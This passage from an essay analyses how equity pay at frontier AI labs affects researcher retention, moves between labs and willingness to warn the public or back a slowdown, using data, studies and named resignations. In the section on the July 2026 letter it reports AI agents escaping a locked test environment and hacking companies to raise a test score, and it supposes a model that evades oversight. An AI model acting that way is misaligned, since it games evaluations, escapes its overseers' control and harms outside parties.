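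Two moves in July 2026 suggest how strong these reasons can be. Noam Shazeer, who had reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars when Google brought him back from Character.AI, left Google again for OpenAI. John Jumper, who had won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry while at Google, went to Anthropic. Shazeer was already rich enough to escape any underclass, and Jumper already had about as much scientific status as anyone can. Both may still have wanted shares before a listing, which Axios names as a common reason for moving. The same month, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, saying the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. The Information then reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Her stated reason is personal, but the work is central to the race to AGI, so her move is consistent with almost any motive.

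Influence is the hardest of these motives to separate from the positional one. Sun points out that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs can decide very large questions, such as whether a lab lets its model be used for mass surveillance or sells it to Chinese companies. Someone who joins a lab to make AI safer wants to be one of those few before the important decisions are made. Her motive is positional by the definition used here, because she seeks influence before AGI makes it hard to gain, but she wants it for other people's sake.

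A researcher who expects AGI soon and plans to give all her money away could still want as much equity as possible before it arrives. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of the world's income to go to foundations and charitable trusts, especially those that spend slowly, and they address their advice on getting rich early to people with favourite causes as well as people with heirs. Anthropic's founders and many of its staff have pledged much of their stock to charity, and Alex Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complains that the listing has enriched a large group of effective altruists and their sympathisers.

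## Does the money keep researchers at their lab?

Equity makes it expensive for researchers to leave a lab, and labs rely on this. But the cost is easy to overstate, because researchers who resign keep whatever has vested, and a rival can compensate them for the equity they forfeit.

### What a researcher loses by leaving

A researcher who resigns loses her unvested equity, along with any growth in it before it would have vested. She may also lose her place in the next tender offer, or have to sell after current staff. An unpaid instalment of a retention bonus, such as the ones OpenAI announced in August 2025, adds to the loss. Growth in her vested shares doesn't count, because she benefits from it wherever she works. The net cost of leaving is roughly:

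(unvested equity × its expected growth) + expected loss on future share sales − (rival's grant × its expected growth)

Suppose a researcher has $6 million of unvested stock in a private lab and expects its value to double. She also owns $3 million of vested stock and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the lab would bar her from future share sales if she left, so her expected loss on that stock is up to $0.6 million. A rival offers her its own stock, which she expects to rise by 50 per cent.

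| | Value today | Value she expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested stock she would lose | $6 million | $12 million |
| Expected loss on future share sales | | $0.6 million |
| Total cost of leaving | | $12.6 million |
| Rival replaces her stock at today's value | $6 million | $9 million |
| Rival makes a larger grant | $8.4 million | $12.6 million |

The first offer would leave her $3.6 million worse off. The second would fully offset what she loses by leaving, so even a slight preference for the rival's project would be enough to move her. The rival has to pay only 40 per cent more than the current value of what she gives up. Unvested equity is most effective at keeping researchers who expect their lab's shares to rise. A colleague with the same holdings who expects the shares to stay flat would lose only $6.6 million, and the rival could win him over with a grant of $4.4 million.

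The rival's grant normally vests over several years too, so the money that frees a researcher from one lab ties her to the next.

A fast-rising share price makes researchers much more expensive for rivals to hire away. A researcher who received a $4 million Anthropic grant in March 2025 would have had about $43 million still unvested at the listing, at the offer price and after the dilution assumed earlier. An equally skilled colleague whose grant, also worth $4 million, came in May 2026 would have had about $5.4 million unvested, which would cost a rival an eighth as much to replace.

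### Retention before Meta's campaign

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, published the most useful baseline in May 2025, just before reports of Meta's largest offers. It found that 80 per cent of the people Anthropic had hired were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes the Anthropic group as people hired between 2021 and early 2023.

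These figures come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. They cover all employees, and Meta's covers the whole company, which cut many thousands of jobs in 2022 and 2023. The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is tiny and would amount to four people among 200 recruits. OpenAI's lower figure is more interesting because a third of its recruits left within two years, even though its valuation rose from about $27 billion to $157 billion towards the end of this period.

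SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was almost eleven to one. Some of this may reflect the companies' sizes. If one lab has 3,000 staff and another has 1,000, and 2 per cent of each move to the other, the larger lab loses 60 people and the smaller one loses 20, even though both workforces are equally loyal. SignalFire doesn't explain in its method note whether the ratios allow for this, but it did say that some of the imbalance was to be expected. Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, reported in January that Anthropic was still drawing alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as intended, away from OpenAI.

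### Meta and Anthropic since the big offers

People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn data, found in August 2026 that Meta had hired 778 research scientists in twelve months and lost 785. It estimated that about 19 per cent of Meta's research scientists left during the year, the highest rate among the four frontier labs it compared.

A loss of 785 people at that rate implies a workforce of about 4,100. Only a small fraction of those people can have received the packages that made the news, so the loss rate can't show whether the packages kept the people who got them. It does suggest the campaign did little for retention across the company. SignalFire's older figure of 64 per cent retention after two years implies a similar loss, about 20 per cent a year, though it covers all of Meta's staff and not just researchers.

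Many of the departures may have been unrelated to rival offers. Orosz (2026), in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, describes how Meta's engineering culture suddenly collapsed that spring, when the company moved engineers into data labelling before a round of layoffs. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, summarises a Reuters report that Meta's leaders had decided to shrink teams by 60 per cent. Zuckerberg changed his mind, but the plan left low morale and a mercenary culture.

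This upheaval may also explain why earlier figures looked much better for Meta. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (August 2025) reported SignalFire's finding that two engineers had joined the company for each one who left over the previous year. However, SignalFire counted engineers, while People in AI counted research scientists.

People in AI found that the number of researchers at Anthropic had grown by about 150 per cent in a year and that their median tenure was only 0.8 years. Hiring that fast can produce such a short median even if nobody leaves, so the figure needn't reflect rapid turnover. For example, a lab might have 100 researchers who have all been there for three years, then hire 150 more at an even pace over the next year. If nobody leaves, the median researcher is now a recruit who arrived ten months ago, and median tenure has fallen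 from 3 years to 0.83.

The firm also found that nearly three quarters of Anthropic's researchers had joined within the past twelve months, which is harder to explain by growth alone. In the imaginary lab the share is 60 per cent. For it to reach three quarters with the same growth, about a third of the original researchers would have to disappear from the count. Some may have resigned, but People in AI selects people by keywords, so a researcher who took a management title could drop out of the data without leaving the company.

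### Did higher pay go with longer stays?

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports on a broader data set that makes it easier to compare labs. The British firm Zeki Data analyzed public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. The analysis may miss some staff because it relies on public information, and it excludes managers and executives.

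| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each person who left (Zeki, via Nolan) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 |

A fast-growing lab will have a high ratio of hires to leavers even if people leave at an ordinary rate, but Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97 per cent a year since 2022. It hired 5.7 people for each one who left, a net gain of 4.7, so adding 97 people to every 100 would involve about 21 departures. The same calculation gives about seven for Anthropic, which grew by 152 per cent a year. This assumes that both labs grew at their average rate in 2025. Even so, the gap between the labs is too wide for growth to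 explain, and it makes changed job titles a more likely explanation than mass resignations for the puzzle in the People in AI figures.

Meta made the largest offers and had the weakest retention, while Anthropic refused to match them and had the strongest. But Anthropic's share price also rose much faster than OpenAI's, so its staff may have had the most to lose by leaving. The labs' retention ranking fits growth in equity better than it fits the size of outside offers.

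That still doesn't prove that equity kept them. Anthropic already led SignalFire's ranking in May 2025, when investors valued it at $61.5 billion and nobody could count on a 24-fold rise. A lab whose shares are rising fast is usually also doing well at research, which is itself a reason to stay. Four labs are too few to separate the two effects.

Departures from DeepMind show how hard it is to separate pay from other reasons for leaving. Of the researchers and engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Current and former staff told Nolan that colleagues had left for large cash offers and for stock in companies about to list. They also described low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. The lab had tightened its rules on publishing research and moved people towards work on its Gemini models.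 One former engineer said that those who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and ended up building products. Thirteen of the 29 researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, have now left.

### Going back to a former employer

The well-known moves between labs are a small part of this movement. Keenable's *57 researchers changed frontier labs since 2025*, compiled by machine from press reports, covers the twenty months to early September 2026. Several people it lists moved more than once. Ethan Knight, for example, left xAI for Meta and then Meta for OpenAI within the same month.

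Many of the others came from Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's start-up. Three of its top executives left in January 2026, in a way Brandom calls "abrupt and seemingly acrimonious", and OpenAI quickly hired them. Keenable's *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gave way to a 2026 scramble* names four founding team members who returned to OpenAI during the year: Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz and Lilian Weng. Others went to Meta, including Andrew Tulloch and Joshua Gross, who had built the start-up's main product, Tinker, according to Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* (2026).

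The founders who returned to OpenAI gave up a lot on paper. Their start-up was less than two years old, so on a normal four-year schedule more than half of each founder's stake would still have been unvested. The start-up had raised about $2 billion, but shares in a young company are hard to sell, while OpenAI had been holding share sales about once a year or more. OpenAI may have replaced some of what the founders lost, but nobody has published what it paid them. If the January departures were as bitter as they looked, money may not have been the main issue.

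A company has some advantages over rivals when it tries to rehire people who left. It knows how good they are, while rivals have to guess. Those who kept vested equity also own part of the company, so they gain if it does well, and they keep that stake if they return.

Returning to a lab is weak evidence of loyalty, though. Metz left OpenAI again for Meta within months. Zoph had also left by June, and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) called his departure unexplained. He joined Google DeepMind in August, according to Keenable.

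Some researchers seem more attached to colleagues than to any company. When John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic, two fellow AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. Equity is less effective in such cases because one person's departure can make a job less attractive to the rest of the team without changing the value of their shares. A retention package for a team's leader may therefore keep several people, and a rival that hires the leader may gain several while paying a premium for only one.

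### Paid non-competes in Britain

Labs can also use contracts to keep researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict non-compete agreements as well as high pay. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used these agreements to bar some of its British staff from working for competitors for up to a year after leaving, with some of them paid during that time. British courts can enforce reasonable non-competes, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids nearly all of them.

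A rival can replace the equity a researcher loses, but not the year she spends waiting to start, in a field that changes every few months. The wait can also cost her a lot of money. Suppose she resigned from DeepMind at the end of May 2025 to join Anthropic, which was then worth $61.5 billion. If she had to wait a year to start, by which time Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, a grant of the same dollar value would buy about one sixteenth as much of the company. Holding her for that year would have cost DeepMind only her pay.

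A non-compete mainly delays people who have already decided to leave, and it may put off recruits who don't want to risk a year out of work when they move on. By Zeki's count, DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26, though non-competes are only one possible reason. Non-competes may also inflate the lab's retention figures, since someone on paid leave can still list DeepMind as her employer on LinkedIn.

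Companies in California have to rely on trade secrets law instead. According to Axios, more than 400 former Apple employees have joined OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates.

### After a large cash-out

No lab has published the monthly departure figures needed to test whether resignations rise after a big share sale, so the only evidence is individual cases. Noam Shazeer stayed at Google for less than two years after the lucrative Character.AI deal. Others at Google stayed for many years while they were able to sell vested shares on the stock market, though their wealth probably made it easier to leave eventually. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years to start a company, Discovery Loop, with three colleagues. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's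 work on game-playing AI, stayed for nearly 13 years before founding Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion.

Anthropic will provide a much larger test. Its listing has already weakened some of the financial reasons for its staff to stay. They no longer need a tender offer to sell their shares, and they can't expect the shares to grow as they did before, since another 24-fold rise would value the company at $36 trillion, more than annual US GDP. Their remaining financial reason to stay is mostly unvested stock.

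The lock-up doesn't require anyone to stay, but it has kept staff from turning most of their wealth into cash, and a cautious person may prefer to keep her salary until she can. That will change when a large number of shares are released after the company's 2026 results.

The earliest employees will be the best test of whether money keeps researchers at their lab. Their original grants have largely vested, so they'll have the most cash and, unless they have received large new grants, relatively little to lose by resigning. If they stay, something other than money is probably keeping them. Recent recruits have yet to receive most of their grants, so they have a financial reason to stay even if they feel no loyalty to the lab.

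A falling share price would make the comparison harder to interpret. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in the chip company Cerebras had dropped sharply within six months of its listing, hurting staff who had kept them. If the same happened at Anthropic, unvested stock would be worth less and cheaper for rivals to replace, so recent recruits might leave too.

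## Does equity make staff less willing to warn or to slow down?

A researcher who stays at a lab isn't necessarily loyal to it. She may stay for her unvested stock while regularly criticising the company, and a colleague who resigns may never criticise it. Whether a researcher would warn the public or support slowing down depends on which of several loyalties she puts first.

Suppose her team finds that a new model sometimes evades oversight, and managers plan to release it anyway. Loyalty to her employer suggests objecting in private and then accepting the decision. Loyalty to her colleagues may stop her from embarrassing the people who trained the model. Loyalty to a mission, such as building AGI safely, could lead her to speak out or to stay quiet, since a scandal might stop a reckless release or might put a lab she trusts less in the lead. Only loyalty to the public clearly favours telling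 a regulator or a journalist.

Equity directly rewards loyalty to the employer. It also means that letting colleagues down can lose them money, because they own the same shares. At Anthropic's offer price, a warning that lowered the share price by 1 per cent would cost the average colleague about $440,000 on paper.

### How equity could bend judgement

The most obvious effect of equity is fear of angering the employer, since a researcher who does so could lose her job and all her unvested stock. She also gains directly when the company grows faster, whether or not she still works there. And she may come to sincerely believe that her lab should keep going, partly because she would benefit if that were true.

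These effects should fade at different times. Fear should mostly end once the stock has vested and the company can't interfere with its sale. The interest in growth lasts until she sells, and a belief may remain even after that.

The two risks also differ in size. Suppose a researcher has $20 million of vested stock and $20 million unvested. If criticising the company in public raises her chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, she can expect to lose $2 million of unvested stock. If her criticism also lowers the share price by 0.1 per cent, she loses another $40,000. In this example, a lone critic's expected loss from dismissal is 50 times her loss from the lower share price.

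The order reverses for a law that slows down every lab. If it cut the share price by 30 per cent, she would lose $12 million, but her job would not be at risk. But one employee's opinion hardly affects whether such a law passes, so the interest in growth should most influence people who can slow a lab down themselves. An Anthropic founder with $19.9 billion of stock loses about $200 million if delaying a release lowers the share price by 1 per cent.

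### Money also lets people leave

Equity makes staff more willing to warn once they have sold it. A researcher with $4 million in the bank can resign, go without a salary for years and say what she likes. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and presumably left with vested stock.

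凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who mocked people who have made enough money in AI that they can now say whatever they want about it. The comment is unkind but probably describes a real effect. If so, equity may delay warnings more than it prevents them. The delay matters because a model can be obsolete within a year, so a warning that arrives two years late may be about systems nobody uses any more.

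### Stock options and silence at companies that misreported

The closest evidence from other industries comes from research on accounting misstatements. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies that misstate their finances give ordinary staff more stock options, and whether those options are associated with staff staying silent. They used 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. The violations covered 1,243 company-years, and the comparison group was every other company in a standard database of executive pay, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016). The averages below come from Posner's (2016) summary.

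| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Misreporting, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Misreporting, during the violation | 2.49% |
| Misreporting, after discovery | 1.67% |
| Comparison group | 1.62% |
| Misreporting, an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Misreporting, no employee did | 2.44% |

Companies where nobody blew the whistle had granted 78 per cent more options than those where somebody did. (The last two figures are both below 2.49 per cent, so they can't come from exactly the same set of companies as the others.) The gap in what staff already held was similar, at 6.14 per cent of the stock in companies without a whistleblower and 3.47 per cent in those with one. Rajgopal told the Wall Street Journal that companies "compensate you for not speaking up".

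The study can't establish that, and it describes its own evidence as circumstantial because it could not observe why anyone kept quiet. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agreed and found the results puzzling in several respects. He offered two other explanations. A company short of cash has reasons both to misstate its accounts and to pay staff in options. A company whose false accounts have inflated its share price can also pay staff cheaply in options.

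Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, tested both explanations on a related pattern, using 9,508 company-years from 2004 to 2016. They found that companies whose staff held more options also did more to inflate their reported earnings, mainly through business decisions such as producing excess inventory or giving customers overly generous credit. Neither shortage of cash nor overvaluation explained the link, which was stronger at companies with fewer employees and weaker at those with more independent boards. But they could not tell whether staff or executives started the manipulation, and they did not study whistleblowing, so Sloan's objections to the original finding still partly apply.

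These results apply only partly to AI labs. Accounting fraud keeps the share price up while it stays hidden, so everyone with options gains from the secret. A warning about AI doesn't necessarily lower the price. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew worldwide attention, and the company listed two months later at a higher valuation than private trades had implied in July. Fraud is also illegal, so an employee can point to the rule her company broke. Most complaints about AI labs are that they take too much risk, which is a matter of judgement and usually not a crime.

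In other respects the pressure at a lab may be greater. Anthropic's non-founder employees own about 15 per cent of the company, against 6 per cent at the silent companies in the study, and each holding is worth far more. The labs also have few employees relative to their value, and Holderness and colleagues found a stronger effect at companies like that. But trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic choose most of its directors, which should reduce the pressure if the finding about independent boards holds there too.

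Silence among staff would matter because outsiders find little on their own. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) found that employees revealed 19 per cent of the frauds in its sample, compared with 14 per cent for auditors and 6 per cent for the US securities regulator. Frontier AI has far fewer experienced auditors than accounting does, so it probably depends even more on employees to reveal problems.

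### What experiments add

Experimenters can assign pay at random, which avoids Sloan's problem. In *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) compared restricted with unrestricted stock. They found that restricted stock could make managers more likely to report wrongdoing when whistleblowers could expect a large reward, but could undermine reporting when there was no large reward. AI researchers hold a great deal of restricted stock, and no US programme pays specifically for reports about dangerous AI, so they are in the second situation.

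In the working paper *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 people what they would do about a fraud. They varied whether the person's options would vest soon or much later, and whether the options were currently worth anything. Among people whose options would vest soon, those with valuable options were more willing to report the fraud than those with worthless ones. If people simply kept quiet when they had more to lose, those with valuable options about to vest would have been the most reluctant.

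Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with something to lose want to stop the fraud before it ruins the company. They also found a less admirable reason: half of those who held options in real life said they would sell if they discovered the fraud and had the chance. That would be illegal, and staff at a private lab could seldom do it anyway. The questions were about imaginary companies, and it is much easier to say you would report a fraud than to do it. But the wish to protect the company could well apply at a lab, where an employee may report a danger internally because a disaster would wipe out the value of her shares, though this gives her much less reason to tell the public.

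The best evidence that self-interest can shape sincere belief comes from a bargaining experiment that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1995. Pairs of students, one acting as plaintiff and the other as defendant, read the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They tried to negotiate a settlement and guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs guessed higher than defendants, even though a biased guess cost them money. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned them afterwards.

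Knowing which side they were on seems to have changed how the students read the evidence. By analogy, someone who studied AI risk for years before joining a lab should be less affected than someone who first thought about it after receiving a stock grant. The students had only small sums at stake and no time to reconsider, so the experiment can't show how large the effect is on researchers who argue about these questions every day, though mostly with people who own the same shares.

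Lab staff still think AI is dangerous despite their equity. Coxon wrote that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030, and Anthropic warned of existential risk in its own listing documents. Self-interest is more likely to affect whether staff conclude that their own lab must therefore build it first. Coxon told Axios about what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic over OpenAI and China. Such fear can help to justify pushing ahead.

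### The letter of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. They were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the episode forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

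A week later, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by a later count (Willison, 2026).

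Many signatories must have owned valuable equity. Dario Amodei signed, and his stake was worth nearly $20 billion at the listing four months later. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed. Nobody has published what the rest owned, and signing did not require anyone to give up a share.

The letter is weak evidence that wealthy staff will accept a slowdown, because it did not ask for one. Signing it also carried little risk of dismissal, since OpenAI's chief executive had signed it and, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company.

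Its terms also suited shareholders. A lab that stops alone for a year loses customers to its rivals, while a joint pause lets every lab keep its place. Suppose stopping alone would cut a lab's value by 40 per cent and a joint pause would cut it by 10. A researcher with $20 million of stock would lose $8 million if the lab stopped alone and $2 million in a joint pause. Somebody who cared only about safety would also prefer a joint pause, because the other labs would carry on if only one stopped.

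Even if all 1,324 signatories had worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, they would have been about one in seven of the two companies' staff, and many worked elsewhere. By contrast, more than 90 per cent of OpenAI's employees signed the letter that brought Altman back in 2023. The comparison is rough, because employees there were trying to save their company in an emergency, with every colleague watching. Still, lab staff have never supported a slowdown as widely as OpenAI's staff supported his return.

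### Coxon and Robinson

Coxon gave up money when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had been there four months, and he told Axios that none of his stock would have vested until he had completed six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. The size of his grant is unknown, but if it was $4 million vesting over four years, staying two more months would have earned him stock worth about $500,000 at the grant-date price.

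He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, though its value is also unknown. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports, urged other staff to rethink their work. If they had listened, his OpenAI shares would have lost value too, which makes it less likely that he spoke out to damage a competitor. Owning those shares may also have made it easier to walk away from his Anthropic equity.

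His case is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does little to show that equity has no effect, because someone four months into a job has had little time to grow attached to the company or get used to the idea of being rich. An employee who has been there four years and has $50 million would be a harder test.

David Robinson had more time to build up a stake. In an Atlantic essay on 3 October, he announced that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led transparency work on its safety team and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures were growing as its systems became more capable. He wanted labs to run like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with layers of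 protection against human error, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Robinson does not seem to have said publicly what he owned or sold. On a normal four-year schedule, about seven-eighths of his first grant would have vested by the time he left. He had also been there long enough to sell some of it in October 2025, and current and former staff could sell again in August 2026. He therefore probably gave up a much smaller share of his grant than Coxon did, and may have left rich. That makes his resignation weaker evidence of how strongly he held his views, though it doesn't weaken his argument about nuclear plants.

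OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The News International reports that OpenAI had also cancelled a model because of problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced models. OpenAI's staff own billions of dollars of its stock, yet the company slowed down after a serious incident, at least for a time.

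Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, went against his own financial interest more directly. He left after eight months with $700,000 of equity that he can't easily sell. He told Roytburg (2026, *'I'm just stuck'*) that the labs are tremendously overvalued, even though his own shares will be worth less if buyers believe him.

### Whether safety-minded staff should stay

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Many of the people he was addressing had millions of dollars at stake, while Bengio, an academic who founded the non-profit safety laboratory LawZero, had no lab stock grant to lose.

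The usual reply is that safety-minded staff do more good inside, and that someone less careful would replace them if they left. They can study the newest models, which outsiders often can't, and they see problems first. They can also win arguments. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe one such victory over Greg Brockman. Some insiders also speak frankly. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, echoed his concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning superintelligent AI, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

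Hubinger said this two months before the listing, while he still worked at Anthropic, which counts against any simple claim that equity keeps staff silent. But he was saying that the problem was unsolved, which Anthropic itself says, so his example doesn't show that staff would accuse their own employer of recklessness. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the time of Robinson's essay. It told reporters that they had mishandled sensitive information, and 凤凰网 reports that Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, thought the company had disclosed too little to justify such a damaging step. Whatever the three did, their dismissal reminded colleagues that employees can lose their jobs over how they handle information.

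The case for staying is strongest for people who can name something they have changed. It is weaker for someone whose work mainly makes models more capable and who expects to have influence later. Staying also pays best, so anyone who decides to stay has reason to check their reasoning. A researcher could ask whether she would still be there in a month if her unvested stock were paid out tomorrow. She could also write down what would make her resign before it happens and before her next grant arrives.

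The disagreement has split Anthropic from part of the movement it came from. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human control. Anthropic replied that it has tried to create a "race to the top on safety" by proving that a careful company can succeed commercially, and said it remains true to that vision.

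Adler's equity, if he has any, is not public. He also has a professional interest in the subject, having co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. But critics of Anthropic also have a financial reason to be polite, because its founders and staff have pledged tens of billions of dollars of stock to charity and safety organisations are obvious candidates to receive some of it. A group that hopes for such a donation has an interest in Anthropic's share price even if it owns no shares. Those who broke with the company in public may have given up funding, though nobody has documented a case.

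### Protecting people who report

Legal protection mainly addresses fear of retaliation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem during training may not qualify. It applies only to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, so neither Coxon's post nor Robinson's essay would have counted. Few of their complaints concerned a specific danger of the kind the act describes.

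The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would go further by covering contractors as well as employees, and by protecting reports of a substantial danger to the public even when nobody had broken a law. Workers could not sign these rights away. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, along with damages and twice their lost pay.

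The amount an AI researcher could recover would depend largely on how courts treat stock. Doubling a year's lost salary at OpenAI's median of $360,000 would give her $720,000, a small part of what she would lose if she had $20 million of unvested stock. She would need the court to count the stock too, and its price may have changed a great deal during the case.

OpenAI backed away from clawing back vested equity in 2024, and a legal ban would require every lab to do the same. Under such a ban, Daniel Kokotajlo could have spoken freely without risking most of his family's wealth. For the ban to be effective at private companies, it would also have to stop them from excluding critics from share sales. It would not protect unvested stock, which is most of what a recent recruit has.

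Rewards could offset the fear instead. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (*Motivating Whistleblowers*, 2017) found that financial rewards made people significantly more likely to report law-breaking that benefits a company at the public's expense, without much weakening their other motives. Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government helped detect it without encouraging frivolous lawsuits.

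Whistleblower rewards would have to be very large to offset the equity an employee could lose. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. SB 53 offers no reward and limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so even a 30 per cent share would be at most $300,000 per violation. To match $20 million of unvested stock at that rate, the penalty would have to be about $67 million. Very large rewards may also reduce reporting. Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which managers respond by telling employees less, so fewer people know enough to report anything. AI labs already have strong commercial reasons to restrict information.

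### Weakening the tie to the share price

Staff who are protected from dismissal still have a financial interest in their lab's growth. To remove it, they have to own less of the lab or not know what they own. In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages someone's assets without telling her what they are. But a researcher who puts $20 million of Anthropic stock into one knows what it holds until the trustee sells the stock. The trustee can't sell during the lock-up, and at a private lab may have to wait for a tender offer. Unvested stock can't go into the trust. For most lab employees, selling vested shares and buying an index fund would achieve nearly as much as a blind trust.

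Donation pledges can make the conflict of interest worse. An employee with $40 million of stock loses $4 million if the price falls by 10 per cent. Suppose she pledges half and Anthropic adds three shares for every one she gives, as its early terms allowed. The same fall now costs her $2 million and her charities $8 million. If she cares as much about the charities' losses as her own, she has two and a half times as much reason to worry about the share price. A binding pledge would reduce the conflict only if the charity received the shares soon and sold them.

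Disclosing equity helps the audience judge a warning, though it doesn't change anyone's incentives. 凤凰网 reports a proposal from X that everyone who announces that they are leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience should say how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. Coxon's warning gained credibility once he explained what he had given up, and Robinson could answer his critics the same way. The rule would be even more useful if applied to people who stay at the labs and advise governments on regulation, since they have more to gain from being believed.

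Disclosure could backfire, however. In an experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues, advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this gave even more inflated advice, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

Labs could avoid some of these problems by giving cash, or a fund that tracks the whole stock market, instead of their own shares to the people who decide whether a model is safe to release. At OpenAI's average stock pay of $1.5 million, replacing the equity of 100 people would cost $150 million a year, less than half a per cent of what the company reportedly spent in 2025. These staff would miss out on any further rise in the shares, so the lab might have to pay them more than their colleagues, and it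 would probably lose some candidates who wanted the stock.
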